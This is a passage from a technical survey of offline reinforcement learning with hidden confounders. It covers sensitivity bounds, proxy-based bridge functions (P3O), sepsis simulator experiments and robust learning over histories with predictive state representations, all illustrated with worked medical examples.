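Kausik and colleagues then searched for a policy with a high lower bound by alternating between worsening the transition probabilities and improving the policy. At $\Gamma=10$, the learned policy moved from the first few squares to a safe corner instead of heading for the goal, which was too far away for success to be likely within 8 steps. Its lower bound eventually exceeded the true values of both the logging policy and the policy from which the search started, so in this case the method guaranteed an improvement despite its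 pessimism.

### When the hidden cause persists

No value of $\Gamma$ corrects the error in the left/right example. Only one action is available at x, so its logged probability is 1 and both $\alpha$ and $\beta$ equal 1 for every $\Gamma$. The ambiguity set therefore still contains only the payment probability of 0.8. The sensitivity model allows for a logger who chose actions using unrecorded information, which is not the source of the error here.

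The error from this kind of failure can be arbitrarily large, as in the $H$-step problem of Kausik and colleagues described earlier. The logger in that problem tossed a coin at every step, so $\Gamma=1$. The one-step estimate is too low there, and a robust bound that never exceeds it is at least as far off. In the left/right example, the bound for left is too high, so an analyst cannot assume that ignoring memory gives a conservative bound.

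Reweighting complete episodes avoids the assumption about memory, but the weights quickly become uninformative. Suppose the logger appeared to choose evenly between two actions and $\Gamma=3$. The correction for each step then lies between 2/3 and 2, so over ten steps the combined correction for an episode can range from 0.017 to 1,024. Kallus and Zhou warn that bounds that allow for arbitrary hidden causes that change over time may be "exponentially conservative" in the number of steps.

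Their own condition is somewhat broader than a fresh draw at each step. It requires the ratio $w$ to be the same for every value of the hidden cause. They argue that this also permits a factor that stays fixed for each person, such as socio-economic status, which can affect access to doctors. But the condition can easily fail for such a factor. If an action helps one group and harms another, a policy that always takes it moves the two groups towards different states, so their ratios differ.

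When a hidden cause is fixed, every step of a person's record contains information about it. If severity in the opening example never changed during a stay, one good outcome would identify the patient as mild. Kausik and colleagues sort whole episodes into groups with similar transitions, evaluate the policy within each group, and average the results, weighted by group size. They prove that this gives an accurate estimate without $\Gamma$, given enough data.

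The guarantee requires the analyst to know the number of groups. Within each group, the log must cover what the policy does. The groups must differ noticeably in at least one state and action that all of them visit often. Episodes must also be long enough for the process to settle into its typical pattern. Some hospital stays may be too short for this, and Kausik and colleagues prove that every method needs some such requirement on episode length.

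They tested the method on a sepsis simulator with 60-step episodes and the patients' diabetes status hidden. The simulated clinicians used that status, but the evaluated policy did not. They also withheld glucose levels from the grouping step, because these would have made the grouping easy. Over 30 trials, the method clearly outperformed evaluation that ignored the hidden status, and a grouping algorithm designed for such mixtures generally did better than a standard one with random starting points. Finding the best single policy for all groups is NP-hard even after the grouping succeeds, so they instead used a method that improves a policy step by step.

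A Markov test cannot reveal a hidden cause that is drawn afresh at each step, but it can reveal a lasting one, which usually makes earlier records informative, as the outcomes would be in the fixed-severity version. If the test rejects, a wider set around the one-step frequencies may therefore not be enough. The title that Bruns-Smith and Zhou now use refers to the same condition, since "observed Markovian marginals" means that the recorded part of the process is Markov.

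### Where the value of Γ comes from

A weakness of the sensitivity model is that the analyst cannot estimate $\Gamma$ from the log. An effective treatment assigned by coin toss would produce the same data as the opening log, with good outcomes in 90% of treated cases and 10% of untreated ones. In that world $\Gamma$ is 1 and the true value of treating everyone is 0.9, whereas in the constructed world $\Gamma$ is 9 and the true value is 0.5. No statistical method can distinguish the two worlds using the log, so the guarantee depends on the analyst's choice of $\Gamma$.

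As the objection says, data from one unchanging logging policy cannot put an upper limit on $\Gamma$. If the logging policy changes, the data can sometimes provide a lower limit. Kausik and colleagues point out that when transition probabilities stay the same over time, the true ones must lie in every step's widened set. The same reasoning works across years. Suppose that in a second year clinicians treated half of all patients regardless of severity, and only 50% of treated patients did well. At $\Gamma=3$, the first year's log implies that treating everyone would give at least 80% good outcomes, while the second year's implies at most 67%. The two ranges first meet at $\Gamma=5$, so $\Gamma$ must be at least 5 if the patients were alike in both years, though the data cannot show that its true value is 9.

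Analysts who have only one stable log usually use a recorded factor, such as blood pressure, as a benchmark. They leave it out, measure how much it changes the odds of treatment, and ask whether anything unrecorded could plausibly matter more. This gives clinicians a concrete question to discuss instead of an abstract number. It is still an argument by analogy, and a doctor's impression at the bedside may influence treatment more than any single measurement in the chart.

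The analyst can make a more modest claim without choosing a value of $\Gamma$, by reporting how large it must be to undermine the recommendation. Suppose trials have shown that another treatment gives 75% good outcomes. In the opening example, the lower bound for the new treatment is $0.95-0.05\Gamma$ for $\Gamma$ up to 9, which falls to 0.75 at $\Gamma=4$. The case for the new treatment therefore holds unless a hidden cause changed the odds of treatment by a factor of 4 or more. If the strongest recorded variable changed the odds by a factor of 3, some readers would wrongly accept the recommendation in this example.

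A threshold is therefore better suited to deciding what to investigate next than to approving a policy. Kallus and Zhou recommend using their bounds to guide further data collection or investment in a randomised trial, not as a substitute for either. For logs with poor coverage, Steier (2025), in *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning*, similarly advises reporting intervals and delaying deployment until more data are available. Hidden causes require a different kind of data, such as data from randomised treatment or measurements of the missing factor. Indirect measurements, or proxies, can be enough under further conditions. Venkatesh and Malikopoulos (2025), in *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Under Confounding*, use them to recover the expected rewards that a confounded log distorts.

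## Pessimistic learning with proxies for the hidden state

An analyst who has indirect measurements of a hidden cause may not need to guess how strongly it influenced the logged actions. In the last section's opening example, clinicians treated 90% of mild patients and 10% of severe ones, so the log showed 90% good outcomes after treatment instead of the 50% that treating everyone would produce. Suppose the log also contained a nurse's note from before the clinician's visit and a laboratory reading, both rough signs of severity. Neither identifies severity reliably, but together they are enough to recover the 50% figure.

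In *Pessimism in the Face of Confounders*, Lu, Min and colleagues (2024) build on this idea with a pessimistic learning method called Proxy variable Pessimistic Policy Optimization (P3O). It is meant for datasets that contain only observations, actions and rewards, where the logging policy depended on a hidden state. The hidden state may persist and respond to the actions, so the problem is a full POMDP.

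### Two proxies and two equations

Statisticians call the underlying technique proximal causal inference. As *Semiparametric proximal causal inference* (2020) explains, the analyst must sort the recorded variables into common causes of treatment and outcome, treatment-side proxies and outcome-side proxies. A treatment-side proxy $Z$ may influence the treatment, but for a given treatment it is related to the outcome only through the hidden cause. An outcome-side proxy $W$ may influence the outcome but is related to the treatment and to $Z$ only through the hidden cause. According to *An Introduction to Proximal Causal Learning* (2020), a pre-treatment measurement of the outcome can sometimes serve as $W$.

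In the example, let $Z$ be the nurse's note, which is reassuring for 80% of mild patients and 30% of severe ones. Let $W$ be the laboratory reading, which is normal for 75% of mild patients and 25% of severe ones. Among patients of the same severity, the note, the reading and the treatment are independent. With unlimited data, the log shows the following for treated patients.

| Nurse's note | Normal reading | Good outcome |
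|---|---|---|
| Reassuring | 73% | 96% |
| Worrying | 61% | 72% |

The analyst looks for a bridge function $h(W)$, which assigns a number to each reading so that its average equals the rate of good outcomes in both rows:

$$0.73\,h(\text{normal})+0.27\,h(\text{abnormal})=0.96,$$
$$0.61\,h(\text{normal})+0.39\,h(\text{abnormal})=0.72.$$

The solution is $h(\text{normal})=1.5$ and $h(\text{abnormal})=-0.5$. Half of all patients have a normal reading, so the average of $h$ over all patients is 0.5, the true rate if everyone received treatment. The untreated patients give the same bridge and the same average, so the estimated treatment effect is zero, which is correct. *What You Observe Determines How You Identify Causal Effects* (2026) uses this kind of two-equation system for two-valued proxies.

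Although 1.5 and −0.5 are not probabilities, $h$ averages to the true rate of good outcomes in each group. The average is 0.75 × 1.5 − 0.25 × 0.5 = 1 among mild patients and 0 among severe patients. The analyst cannot see the groups, but the two equations determine these averages. Treated patients with a reassuring note are 96% mild, and those with a worrying note are 72% mild. If $h$ were wrong on average for either group, the errors would have to cancel in both mixtures, which is impossible because the proportions differ. The reading does not depend on the treatment once severity is fixed, so averaging $h$ over all patients gives the rate of good outcomes if everyone were treated.

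The calculation amounts to drawing a line through two points, with good-outcome rates of 61% and 73%, and extending it down to 50%. The rate of good outcomes rises by two percentage points for every extra percentage point of normal readings. Overstating the outcome rate in the lower row by one point would therefore move the answer from 50% to 52%. If the note were reassuring for 55% of mild patients and 45% of severe ones, the two points would be much closer together, and the same error would move the answer to 61.5%.

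### A chain of bridge functions

P3O takes its proxies from the record itself. For a policy that uses only the current observation, $W_h$ is the current observation $O_h$ and $Z_h$ is the previous one, $O_{h-1}$. Each policy $\pi$ has its own bridge functions $b_1,\dots,b_H$, one per step, which the algorithm works out backwards from $b_{H+1}=0$:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[b_h(A_h,W_h)\mid A_h,Z_h\big]=\mathbb{E}\Big[\pi_h(A_h\mid O_h,\tau_{h-1})\Big\{R_h+\gamma\sum_{a'}b_{h+1}(a',W_{h+1})\Big\}\,\Big|\,A_h,Z_h\Big].$$

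Both averages are over the logged data, and $\tau_{h-1}$ is the part of the history that the policy uses. The braces correspond to an ordinary one-step backup. The factor $\pi_h$ weights each logged action by the probability that the new policy would take it. Lu and colleagues prove that the value of the policy is

$$V(\pi)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_a b_1(a,W_1)\Big].$$

In the one-step example, if the policy always treats, $b_1(\text{treat},W)$ is the function $h$ and $b_1(\text{do not treat},W)$ is zero.

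A policy with memory needs a different treatment-side proxy $Z$. An observation that the new policy acts on can affect the reward other than through the current hidden state, so it cannot serve as $Z$. Lu and colleagues take $Z$ from before the last $k$ steps if the policy uses those steps, and from before the first decision if it uses the full history. An older observation usually carries less information about the current hidden state.

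### Estimating the bridges and taking the worst case

For one logged record, let $\delta$ be the difference between $b_h(A_h,W_h)$ and the quantity inside the average on the right of the bridge equation. A correct bridge makes $\delta$ average zero for every combination of $A_h$ and $Z_h$. Choosing the function with the smallest average $\delta^2$ does not achieve this. Among treated patients in the example, the correct bridge has an average $\delta^2$ of 0.75, because the reading is a very noisy sign of severity. The constant function 0.9 has an average of only 0.09, but it reproduces the misleading logged rate.

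P3O therefore uses a minimax estimate, in which a second function $g(A_h,Z_h)$, the critic, searches for combinations where the average difference is not zero. The loss of a candidate bridge is

$$\max_g\;\mathbb{E}\big[\delta\,g(A_h,Z_h)-\lambda\,g(A_h,Z_h)^2\big].$$

If $\ell$ is the average of $\delta$ for given values of $A_h$ and $Z_h$, the best critic is $\ell/2\lambda$ and the loss is $\mathbb{E}[\ell^2]/4\lambda$, which no longer includes the noise. The correct bridge now has zero loss, while the constant 0.9 has a positive loss because it is 0.06 too low in one row of the table and 0.18 too high in the other.

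With finite data, several chains of bridge functions may fit about equally well. For each policy, Lu and colleagues build a confidence region that contains every chain whose estimated loss at each step is within a margin $\xi$ of the lowest loss attainable with the same next-step function. So whether a candidate for $b_h$ is acceptable depends on the candidate for $b_{h+1}$. The policy's pessimistic value is the lowest estimate of $V(\pi)$ from any chain in its region. P3O returns the policy with the highest pessimistic value.

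### The guarantee and its dependence on the horizon

Let $\pi^*$ be the best policy in the class $\Pi$ that the algorithm searches. With high probability after $n$ trajectories of length $H$, the loss satisfies

$$V(\pi^*)-V(\hat\pi)\;\le\;c\,H\sqrt{C^{\pi^*}}\,M_{\mathbb B}M_{\mathbb G}\sqrt{\frac{\log(|\mathbb B||\Pi|H/\zeta)}{n}}\;+\;c\,H\sqrt{C^{\pi^*}M_{\mathbb G}}\;\varepsilon_{\mathbb B}^{1/4}.$$

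Here $\mathbb B$ and $\mathbb G$ are the sets of candidate bridges and critics, $M_{\mathbb B}$ and $M_{\mathbb G}$ bound the size of their values, and $c$ is a constant. The number $\zeta$ depends on the allowed failure probability and the complexity of $\mathbb G$. The coefficient $C^{\pi^*}$ measures coverage, and $\varepsilon_{\mathbb B}$ is the mean squared error that remains in the bridge equations even with the best candidates.

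With high probability, the true chain lies in each policy's region, so the loss is at most about the width of the region for $\pi^*$, as with other pessimistic methods. Lu and colleagues bound that width by adding up the errors in the bridge equations over the $H$ steps. They show that every chain in the region has errors of order $1/\sqrt n$.

If $\varepsilon_{\mathbb B}$ is zero and the other factors stay fixed, it takes about four times as many trajectories to halve the loss, or to keep it the same when episodes are twice as long. When the candidates are linear in $d$ features, the loss is of order $\sqrt{C^{\pi^*}H^3d/n}$, so keeping it the same in episodes twice as long takes about eight times as many trajectories. The loss can grow faster with $H$ than these rates because $M_{\mathbb B}$ must be at least as large as the policy's value, which can grow in proportion to $H$, and because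 coverage usually deteriorates in longer episodes. The fourth root also magnifies small errors in the candidate set, so a mean squared error of 0.0001 contributes a term proportional to 0.1.

### What the proxies and the log must satisfy

The bridge functions exist only if the proxies are informative enough. For finitely many states and policies that use only the current observation, Lu and colleagues give a sufficient condition: the table of probabilities of $O_h$ for each hidden state and the corresponding table for $O_{h-1}$ must both have rank equal to the number of hidden states. This requires at least as many possible observations as hidden states, and no hidden state may produce the same distribution of observations as a mixture of others. Statisticians often state a more general requirement, called completeness, which means that the proxy carries some information about every feature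 of the hidden state.

Exact state aliasing violates this condition. In the left/right example, situations A and B both produce x, so no function of the current observation can have different averages in the two. The previous observation doesn't help because it is the same in every episode. Solving the bridge equations with these proxies gives left a value of 1.3, the same wrong value as before. P3O can handle noisy observations of the hidden state, but not states that always produce the same observation.

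The previous observation is also useless if the hidden cause is drawn independently at each step, as in the severity example, because yesterday's reading then contains no information about today's severity. The note and the reading in that example therefore had to come from the same step. The sensitivity bounds of the last section work better for such causes.

Coverage now concerns hidden states and histories. Lu and colleagues define $C^{\pi^*}$ through a weight bridge $q(A_h,Z_h)$, whose average for each hidden state, history and action equals

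$$\frac{P^{\pi^*}(S_h,\tau_{h-1})}{P^{\beta}(S_h,\tau_{h-1})\,\beta(A_h\mid S_h)},$$

where $P^{\pi^*}$ and $P^\beta$ are probabilities under the best policy and the logging policy $\beta$. The coefficient is the largest mean square of $q$ over the steps. If the log contained severity in the one-step example, the coefficient would be about 11. With only the nurse's note as a proxy for it, the coefficient rises to about 70, which makes the bound on the loss 2.5 times as large.

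The bound depends only on the best policy's coefficient, a condition known as partial coverage. But every policy in the class must reach only hidden states and histories that the logger reaches with positive probability. Lu and colleagues call this a regularity condition, because the size of the ratio for other policies doesn't affect the bound. It is still restrictive, because the analyst has to exclude some policies in advance, using facts about hidden states that the log does not contain. In an MDP, pessimism can instead give an untried action a score of zero.

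The candidate sets must also be rich enough that, for every policy and every candidate next-step function, $\mathbb B$ contains a function that nearly solves the bridge equation and $\mathbb G$ contains the matching critic. This condition is the counterpart of Bellman completeness in MDPs. The size of the policy class appears in the bound, and the algorithm needs a separate confidence region for each policy. The class can be enormous if policies use long histories.

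Lu and colleagues do not test P3O on data. They only illustrate how it could apply to sepsis, with the patient's earlier readings as $Z$ and current readings as $W$.

### A sepsis simulator with missing diabetes records

The evaluation step has experimental support. *Off-Policy Evaluation in Partially Observable Environments* (Tennenholtz, Mannor and Shalit, 2019) showed how to evaluate a policy when the logger saw the hidden state, for problems with finitely many states and observations. *A Minimax Learning Approach to Off-Policy Evaluation* (Shi, Uehara and colleagues, 2021) and *Proximal Reinforcement Learning* (Bennett and Kallus, 2021) used bridge functions to extend this to large or continuous problems. *Proximal Reinforcement Learning* combines value bridges with weight bridges, so that the bias depends on products of their errors.

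Bennett and Kallus first tested their method on a small problem with three hidden states, where the observation was correct 80% of the time. As the log grew from 200 to 10,000 episodes, their estimates approached the true values of all three policies they evaluated. An estimate that treated observations as states was clearly biased for two of the three, but it varied less from one log to another. An earlier method by Tennenholtz and colleagues performed poorly.

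Their second experiment used a sepsis simulator with episodes of three steps. At each step, the simulated clinician decides whether to give antibiotics, vasopressors and ventilation. The reward depends on how many vital signs are in a safe range. For a random 25% of patients, the log listed diabetes status as negative whether or not the patient had diabetes. The logging policy followed the best policy for the true state 90% of the time and otherwise chose actions at random.

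Bennett and Kallus then fitted an MDP to 10,000 logged episodes, as an unsuspecting analyst would, and computed its best policy. To evaluate this policy, they drew 50 new logs of 10,000 episodes each. The policy's true value was −2.275, worse than the logging policy's −1.799.

| Method | Mean estimate (± standard deviation) | Root mean squared error | Logs in which it correctly ranked the new policy below the old |
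|---|---|---|---|
| Proximal, best single setting | −2.370 ± 0.597 | 0.599 | 82% |
| Proximal, automatic setting | −2.459 ± 0.182 | 0.258 | 100% |
| Fitted MDP | −1.261 ± 0.054 | 1.015 | 0% |

The fitted MDP got the direction of the change wrong in every log. Its estimates also varied very little, with an average error almost 19 times their standard deviation, so a penalty for sampling error alone would have to be implausibly large to prevent this mistake.

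The proximal estimates are much less stable. The "best single setting" was the one of 81 technical settings with the lowest error, which an analyst could not identify without knowing the true value. The automatic method tries all 81, discards estimates outside the range of observed rewards, and takes the median of the rest. It doesn't require the true value, but Bennett and Kallus designed it after seeing in their first experiment that bad settings tend to give wildly implausible estimates, so it may work less well where bad estimates look plausible.

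The simulator has 2,880 hidden states but only 1,440 possible observations, so it fails the counting condition that would guarantee bridges for every outcome. Bridges may still exist for the rewards in this problem, or approximate ones may be good enough. The good result is therefore encouraging, but the experiment doesn't show how accurate the method is when the rank condition holds, or in episodes longer than three steps. It also evaluates only one policy and doesn't test P3O's confidence regions or its search for the best policy.

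### Later methods for confounded POMDPs

*Model-based Reinforcement Learning for Confounded POMDPs* (Hong, Qi and Xu, 2024) removes P3O's restriction on the size of the policy class. Its bridges describe how rewards and observations arise, instead of the value of a particular policy, so the same confidence regions work for all policies. As in P3O, the data need to cover only the best policy well.

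But the estimation problem is harder, because the bridge equations must hold for every possible reward and observation, not just for an average. Hong and colleagues prove that the loss shrinks at a rate that depends on how smooth the bridges are, but never faster than $N^{-1/4}$, where $N$ is the number of trajectories in the second of two estimation stages. Halving the guaranteed loss then takes at least 16 times as many trajectories, compared with four times for P3O. They expect their approach to suit large policy classes and P3O to suit small ones with many possible observations or rewards. Their method still needs a practical implementation and experiments.

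An earlier method from the same group uses policy gradients, which improve a policy through many small changes in the direction that raises its estimated value. It can search for policies that depend on the history, but Hong and colleagues acknowledge that it requires the log to cover the trajectories of all policies. Such coverage is hard to verify, and pessimism was supposed to make it unnecessary.

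Even evaluating a single policy can take far more data when the policy uses memory. *Breaking the Order Barrier* (Kuang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) bounds the evaluation error after $n$ episodes of length $T$ in problems with finite numbers of observations, $|\mathcal O|$, and actions, $|\mathcal A|$. The bound is of order $T\sqrt{|\mathcal O||\mathcal A|}/\sqrt n$ for a memoryless policy and $T(|\mathcal O||\mathcal A|)^{T/2}/\sqrt n$ for a policy that uses the full history. With two observations, two actions and ten steps, the second bound is 512 times the first, so reaching the same guaranteed accuracy takes about 260,000 times as many episodes. Under certain rank conditions, the rate improves to $T^{1.5}/\sqrt n$.

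Other work changes what the logged action may depend on or what the proxies correct. P3O assumes that the action depends only on the hidden state. *Reinforcement Learning with Continuous Actions Under Unmeasured Confounding* (2025) lets the action depend on the recorded observation too, but needs an additional reward-side proxy at each step. Venkatesh and Malikopoulos combine their proxy-corrected rewards with transition probabilities averaged over the logging policy's behavior to form a substitute MDP that ordinary planning methods can solve.

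### Checking the proxies

In the severity example, the analyst can check part of the rank condition from the log. Normal readings are more common after reassuring notes than after worrying ones, so the two equations have a unique solution. *Testability of Instrumental Variables in Additive Nonlinear, Non-Constant Effects Models* (2024) points to formal rank tests for discrete variables. Such a test can reveal proxies that are too weak, but it cannot show that severity has only two levels. Bennett and Kallus likewise derive completeness from an invertible table of observed frequencies only by assuming that there are no more hidden states than observations.

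For continuous variables, completeness is untestable without restrictions on the model, even if the analyst could observe the hidden cause, as *Identifying effects of multiple treatments in the presence of unmeasured confounding* (2020) explains. Defenders of the assumption reply that many common families of distributions satisfy it, and *Proximal Causal Inference for Time Series from N-of-1Mobile Device Data* (2026) makes the same point. Completeness is therefore a reasonable working assumption, but the analyst still has to argue that the data come from such a family.

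Adding more proxies may not ensure completeness. *ProximalFM* (2026) uses simulated data, in which the hidden factors are known, to measure how much each set of proxies improves the prediction of each factor. The correlation between the number of proxy variables and their average usefulness was only 0.166. Completeness can also fail when average usefulness is high, because missing a single factor is enough to break it.

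The assumptions about each proxy's role are harder still to check. Suppose the laboratory took its reading after treatment, and treatment raised the chance of a normal reading by 10 percentage points in both severity groups. The equations would still have a unique solution, but it would imply good outcomes for 40% of patients if everyone received treatment and 60% if no one did, when both true figures are 50%. A third kind of nurse's note would not reveal the error, because the same wrong solution would also satisfy the equation it added.

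Some mistakes can be detected because they leave the bridge equations with no solution. In the left/right example, adding the previous action to $Z$ would require the bridge at x to equal 0 after going left and 1 after going right, which no function of x can do. When several assignments of roles have solutions, *Identification multiplicity across study designs* (2026) treats them as competing causal hypotheses, each of which needs its own justification. The analyst cannot choose one just because its answer is the most attractive.

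Knowing how the record was made can provide part of that justification. A time stamp can confirm that a reading came before the treatment, which rules out the error in the laboratory example, but it can't establish that the nurse's note is a valid $Z$. If a worrying note also led colleagues to watch the patient more closely, the note could affect the outcome directly, and the analyst would have to ask the staff whether that happened.

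## Robust offline learning over histories, and how much data it needs

P3O needs proxies because the logger chose actions based on a hidden state. If the logger's choices depended only on recorded information, the analyst can restore the Markov property more simply by treating the whole history as the state. For each history and action, the logged frequencies then converge to the true distribution of what follows, regardless of how the logger used that information, so the pessimistic guarantees for MDPs apply again.

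The drawback, as with the houseplant, is the number of histories. With three possible observations and two actions, there are about 60 million possible histories after ten steps and $3.7\times10^{15}$ after twenty. A log of a million episodes would contain almost none of the twenty-step histories.

Coverage also deteriorates exponentially. The probability of a history is a product of the policy's action probabilities and the environment's observation probabilities. The environment's factors are the same under the evaluated policy $\pi$ and the logging policy $\beta$, so they cancel in the ratio:

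$$\frac{\Pr_\pi(o_1,a_1,\dots,o_t,a_t)}{\Pr_\beta(o_1,a_1,\dots,o_t,a_t)}=\prod_{k=1}^{t}\frac{\pi(a_k\mid h_k)}{\beta(a_k\mid h_k)},$$

where $h_k$ is everything recorded before action $a_k$. Jiang and Xie point out that these are the weights of importance sampling, so most value-based methods lose their advantage over it. If the logger takes the new policy's action half the time, the ratio reaches about a million after 20 steps. If the logger takes it 90% of the time, the ratio is only 8. Whole histories are therefore affordable as states in short episodes, or when the new policy stays very close to the old one.

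### Summarising a history by what it predicts

Many histories differ only in ways that don't affect the future. A predictive state representation therefore describes a history by the probabilities of a few tests, called core tests. A test is a sequence of future actions and observations, and its probability is the chance of seeing those observations if the agent takes those actions. The probability of any other test is a fixed linear function of the core tests' probabilities. Littman and Sutton introduced these representations in 2001.

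For example, suppose the agent in the tiger problem only listens, and each sound comes from the tiger's side with probability 0.7. Let $q$ be the probability that the next sound comes from the left. The probability that the next two sounds both come from the left is then $q-0.21$, whatever the history. After a sound from the left, the new value of $q$ is $(q-0.21)/q$, and after a sound from the right it is $0.21/(1-q)$. Starting from 0.5, a sound from the left raises $q$ to 0.58, and a sound from the right then returns it to 0.5. The histories "left" and "left, right, left" therefore have the same $q$ and the same predictions for everything that follows. Here $q$ is a state, although no fixed window of recent sounds is one, and the analyst can update $q$ without referring to the tiger's position.

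The number of core tests depends on the rank of a table with one row for each history and one column for each possible future. In a POMDP, this rank cannot exceed the number of hidden states, so a process with billions of histories may need only a few core tests.

### Two ambiguity sets over histories

*Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning for Non-Markovian Decision Processes* (Huang, Liang and Yang, 2024) uses these representations to learn robust policies from logged data. It assumes that the data come from a nominal model $P_0$ and that the environment may differ from $P_0$ when the agent acts. The ambiguity set accounts for this difference, and a separate penalty accounts for sampling error.

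They consider two kinds of set. One limits how far the next-step prediction may move after each history:

$$D\big(P(\cdot\mid h,a),\,P_0(\cdot\mid h,a)\big)\le\xi\quad\text{for every history }h\text{ and action }a.$$

In an MDP, this reduces to an (s,a)-rectangular set. The other kind limits how far the distribution of the complete observation sequence may move:

$$D\big(P(o_{1:H}\mid a_{1:H}),\,P_0(o_{1:H}\mid a_{1:H})\big)\le\xi\quad\text{for every action sequence }a_{1:H}.$$

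The distance $D$ is either total variation, which is half the sum of the absolute differences in probability, or the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence.

The same $\xi$ allows much more change in the step-by-step set than in the trajectory set. Suppose a failure never occurs under the nominal model, the agent follows a fixed plan with 20 transitions, and $\xi$ is 0.05 in total variation. The step-by-step set allows a 5% chance of failure at every transition, so the overall chance can reach $1-0.95^{20}$, or about 64%. In the trajectory set, the overall chance is at most 5%. The trajectory set therefore suits an analyst who expects a small total change, while the step-by-step set suits one who fears a disturbance at every step.

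One computational advantage of the step-by-step set is that nature chooses separately after each history, so a backward recursion gives the robust value. If the true environment stays within $\xi$ of the nominal model after every history, the set also meets the covering condition for a valid lower bound. For the trajectory set, Huang and colleagues replace the recursion with an equivalent maximisation problem. They describe this form as more practical to implement, but it has at least one variable for every action sequence, which means over half a million variables with two actions and 20 steps.

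### From the log to a lower bound

The algorithm of Huang and colleagues first finds the low-rank model that makes the logged episodes most likely. It then distils the data by discarding episodes to which the fitted model assigns almost zero probability. The proof needs this step because the model's predictions could be unreliable for histories in such episodes. An earlier method built the requirement of non-negligible probability into the fitting problem, whereas distillation allows ordinary maximum likelihood.

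The cut-off is $\delta/\big(N(|\mathcal O||\mathcal A|)^{2H}\big)$ for $N$ episodes and failure probability $\delta$. With three observations, two actions, ten steps, 10,000 episodes and $\delta=0.05$, it is about $10^{-21}$. If all 60 million possible episodes were equally likely, each would have probability of about $10^{-8}$, so the cut-off removes very little. Huang and colleagues prove that, with high probability, a constant fraction of the data remains.

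The algorithm then divides the remaining episodes into $H$ groups, one for each step, and calculates a penalty. Write $\hat\psi_h$ for the estimated vector of core-test probabilities after step $h$. The penalty for a complete episode is

$$\hat b=\min\Big\{\alpha\sqrt{\textstyle\sum_h\hat\psi_h^\top\hat U_h^{-1}\hat\psi_h},\;1\Big\},\qquad \hat U_h=\lambda I+\sum_{\text{group }h}\hat\psi_h\hat\psi_h^\top,$$

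where $\alpha$ and $\lambda$ are constants. It is large when the episode passes through predictions unlike those in the data. If each vector simply indicated one of several states, the contribution of a state with $N_h$ logged visits would be $1/(\lambda+N_h)$. The penalty for a single step would then be $\alpha/\sqrt{\lambda+N_h}$, almost the same as the count-based penalty of Jin, Yang and Wang. With general vectors, different histories with similar predictions count as evidence about each other, as "left" and "left, right, left" should in the tiger problem.

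For each policy, the algorithm calculates the robust value around the fitted model and subtracts a multiple of the expected penalty. This gives a lower confidence bound on the true robust value, and the algorithm returns the policy with the highest bound.

### What the 1/ε² rate requires

Huang and colleagues prove that the robust value of a policy learned from $N$ episodes falls short of the best achievable by at most a constant times $\sqrt{C_p/N}$, where $C_p$ is a coverage coefficient. Getting within $\varepsilon$ of the best value therefore takes on the order of $1/\varepsilon^2$ episodes, the same rate as in an MDP. The other factors in the bound depend on several conditions.

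The nominal model must have low rank, and the analyst must know a valid set of core tests in advance. If the set has too few tests, the representation merges histories whose differences show up only in futures the tests do not cover, and the state is aliased again.

The core tests must also be well-conditioned, meaning small errors in their probabilities cause only moderate errors in other predictions. In the tiger problem, the probability that the tiger is on the left is $(q-0.3)/0.4$, so an error of 0.01 in $q$ becomes an error of 0.025. If the sounds were correct only 51% of the time, the same error would become 0.5. The bound on the loss contains a term proportional to $1/\gamma^3$, where $\gamma$ measures conditioning, not discounting. Halving $\gamma$ can therefore multiply the number of episodes needed by 64. The logger must also take the actions in the core tests reasonably often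 after every history.

The coefficient $C_p$ compares prediction vectors instead of histories:

$$C_p=\max_h\max_x\frac{x^\top\mathbb E_{\pi^*}[\psi_h\psi_h^\top]\,x}{x^\top\mathbb E_{\beta}[\psi_h\psi_h^\top]\,x}.$$

Suppose the logger in the tiger problem listens or waits with equal probability, and the best policy listens 20 times. The ratio of history probabilities reaches about a million. But the logger hears about ten sounds and forms similar predictions, so $C_p$ is at most 4. The last action contributes a factor of 2, and the difference in predictions contributes at most another factor of 2.

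Unlike the trajectory set, the step-by-step ambiguity set brings in a further factor, $C_B$, the largest ratio between an episode's probability under any model in the set and under the nominal model. Huang and colleagues argue that $C_B$ is probably small for the KL version, because the average logarithm of this ratio is at most $\xi h$ after $h$ steps. But a bound on the average does not bound the maximum, $C_B$. With $\xi=0.021$, a model in the set can double the probability of an event from 5% to 10% at every step. The average log-ratio after 20 steps is then at most 0.42, but an episode in which the event happens at all 20 steps becomes about a million times more likely.

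The number of episodes in the bound grows polynomially but steeply with episode length. If the analyst allows every table of probabilities with the given rank, it grows roughly as $H^8$ with the other factors fixed, so doubling the episode length multiplies it by about 250. The theorem therefore shows that robust learning over histories need not require exponentially many episodes, but its constants are too large for an analyst to calculate from it how many patients or trials would be enough.

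Huang and colleagues also give an algorithm for processes without low rank. It keeps all models that fit the data about equally well and takes the worst case over these models and the ambiguity set around each. The bound has fewer factors, but its coverage coefficient averages the squared ratios of history probabilities. In the listening example, that coefficient is about 2 million, so without the low-rank assumption the amount of data needed is exponential again.

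### Using the future to evaluate a policy

Researchers have studied the data requirements in more detail for a simpler problem, estimating the value of one fixed policy without an ambiguity set. Uehara, Kiyohara and colleagues (2022), in *Future-Dependent Value-Based Off-Policy Evaluation in POMDPs*, introduced future-dependent value functions for this purpose. Such a function $g$ assigns a number to the logged future from step $h$ onward, so that its average in each hidden state equals the evaluated policy's true value there:

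$$\mathbb E_\beta\big[g(\text{future})\mid s_h\big]=V^\pi(s_h).$$

The method resembles the bridge functions of the last section. It uses the future as a proxy for the hidden state and the history to form the equations that determine $g$.

For a policy without memory, the guarantee contains a coverage ratio over hidden states, which can be far smaller than the ratio over histories. However, *On the Curses of Future and History in Future-dependent Value Functions* (Zhang and Jiang, 2024) showed that other terms in the guarantee, including the size of $g$, can still grow exponentially. If the evaluated policy is the one that logged the data, $g$ can be the sum of future rewards. If not, an obvious choice is to multiply that sum by the importance weights, but these are exponentially large.

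Zhang and Jiang give two conditions that keep the terms small. One of them, outcome coverage, requires the logged future to contain enough information about the current hidden state, in the directions that matter for the policy's value. Suppose a state has value 1 if the tiger is on the left and 0 otherwise, and the log contains one more sound. If sounds are correct 70% of the time, $g$ must be 1.75 for a sound from the left and −0.75 for one from the right. If they are correct only 51% of the time, $g$ must be 25.5 and −24.5, and these larger values make the estimate much noisier.

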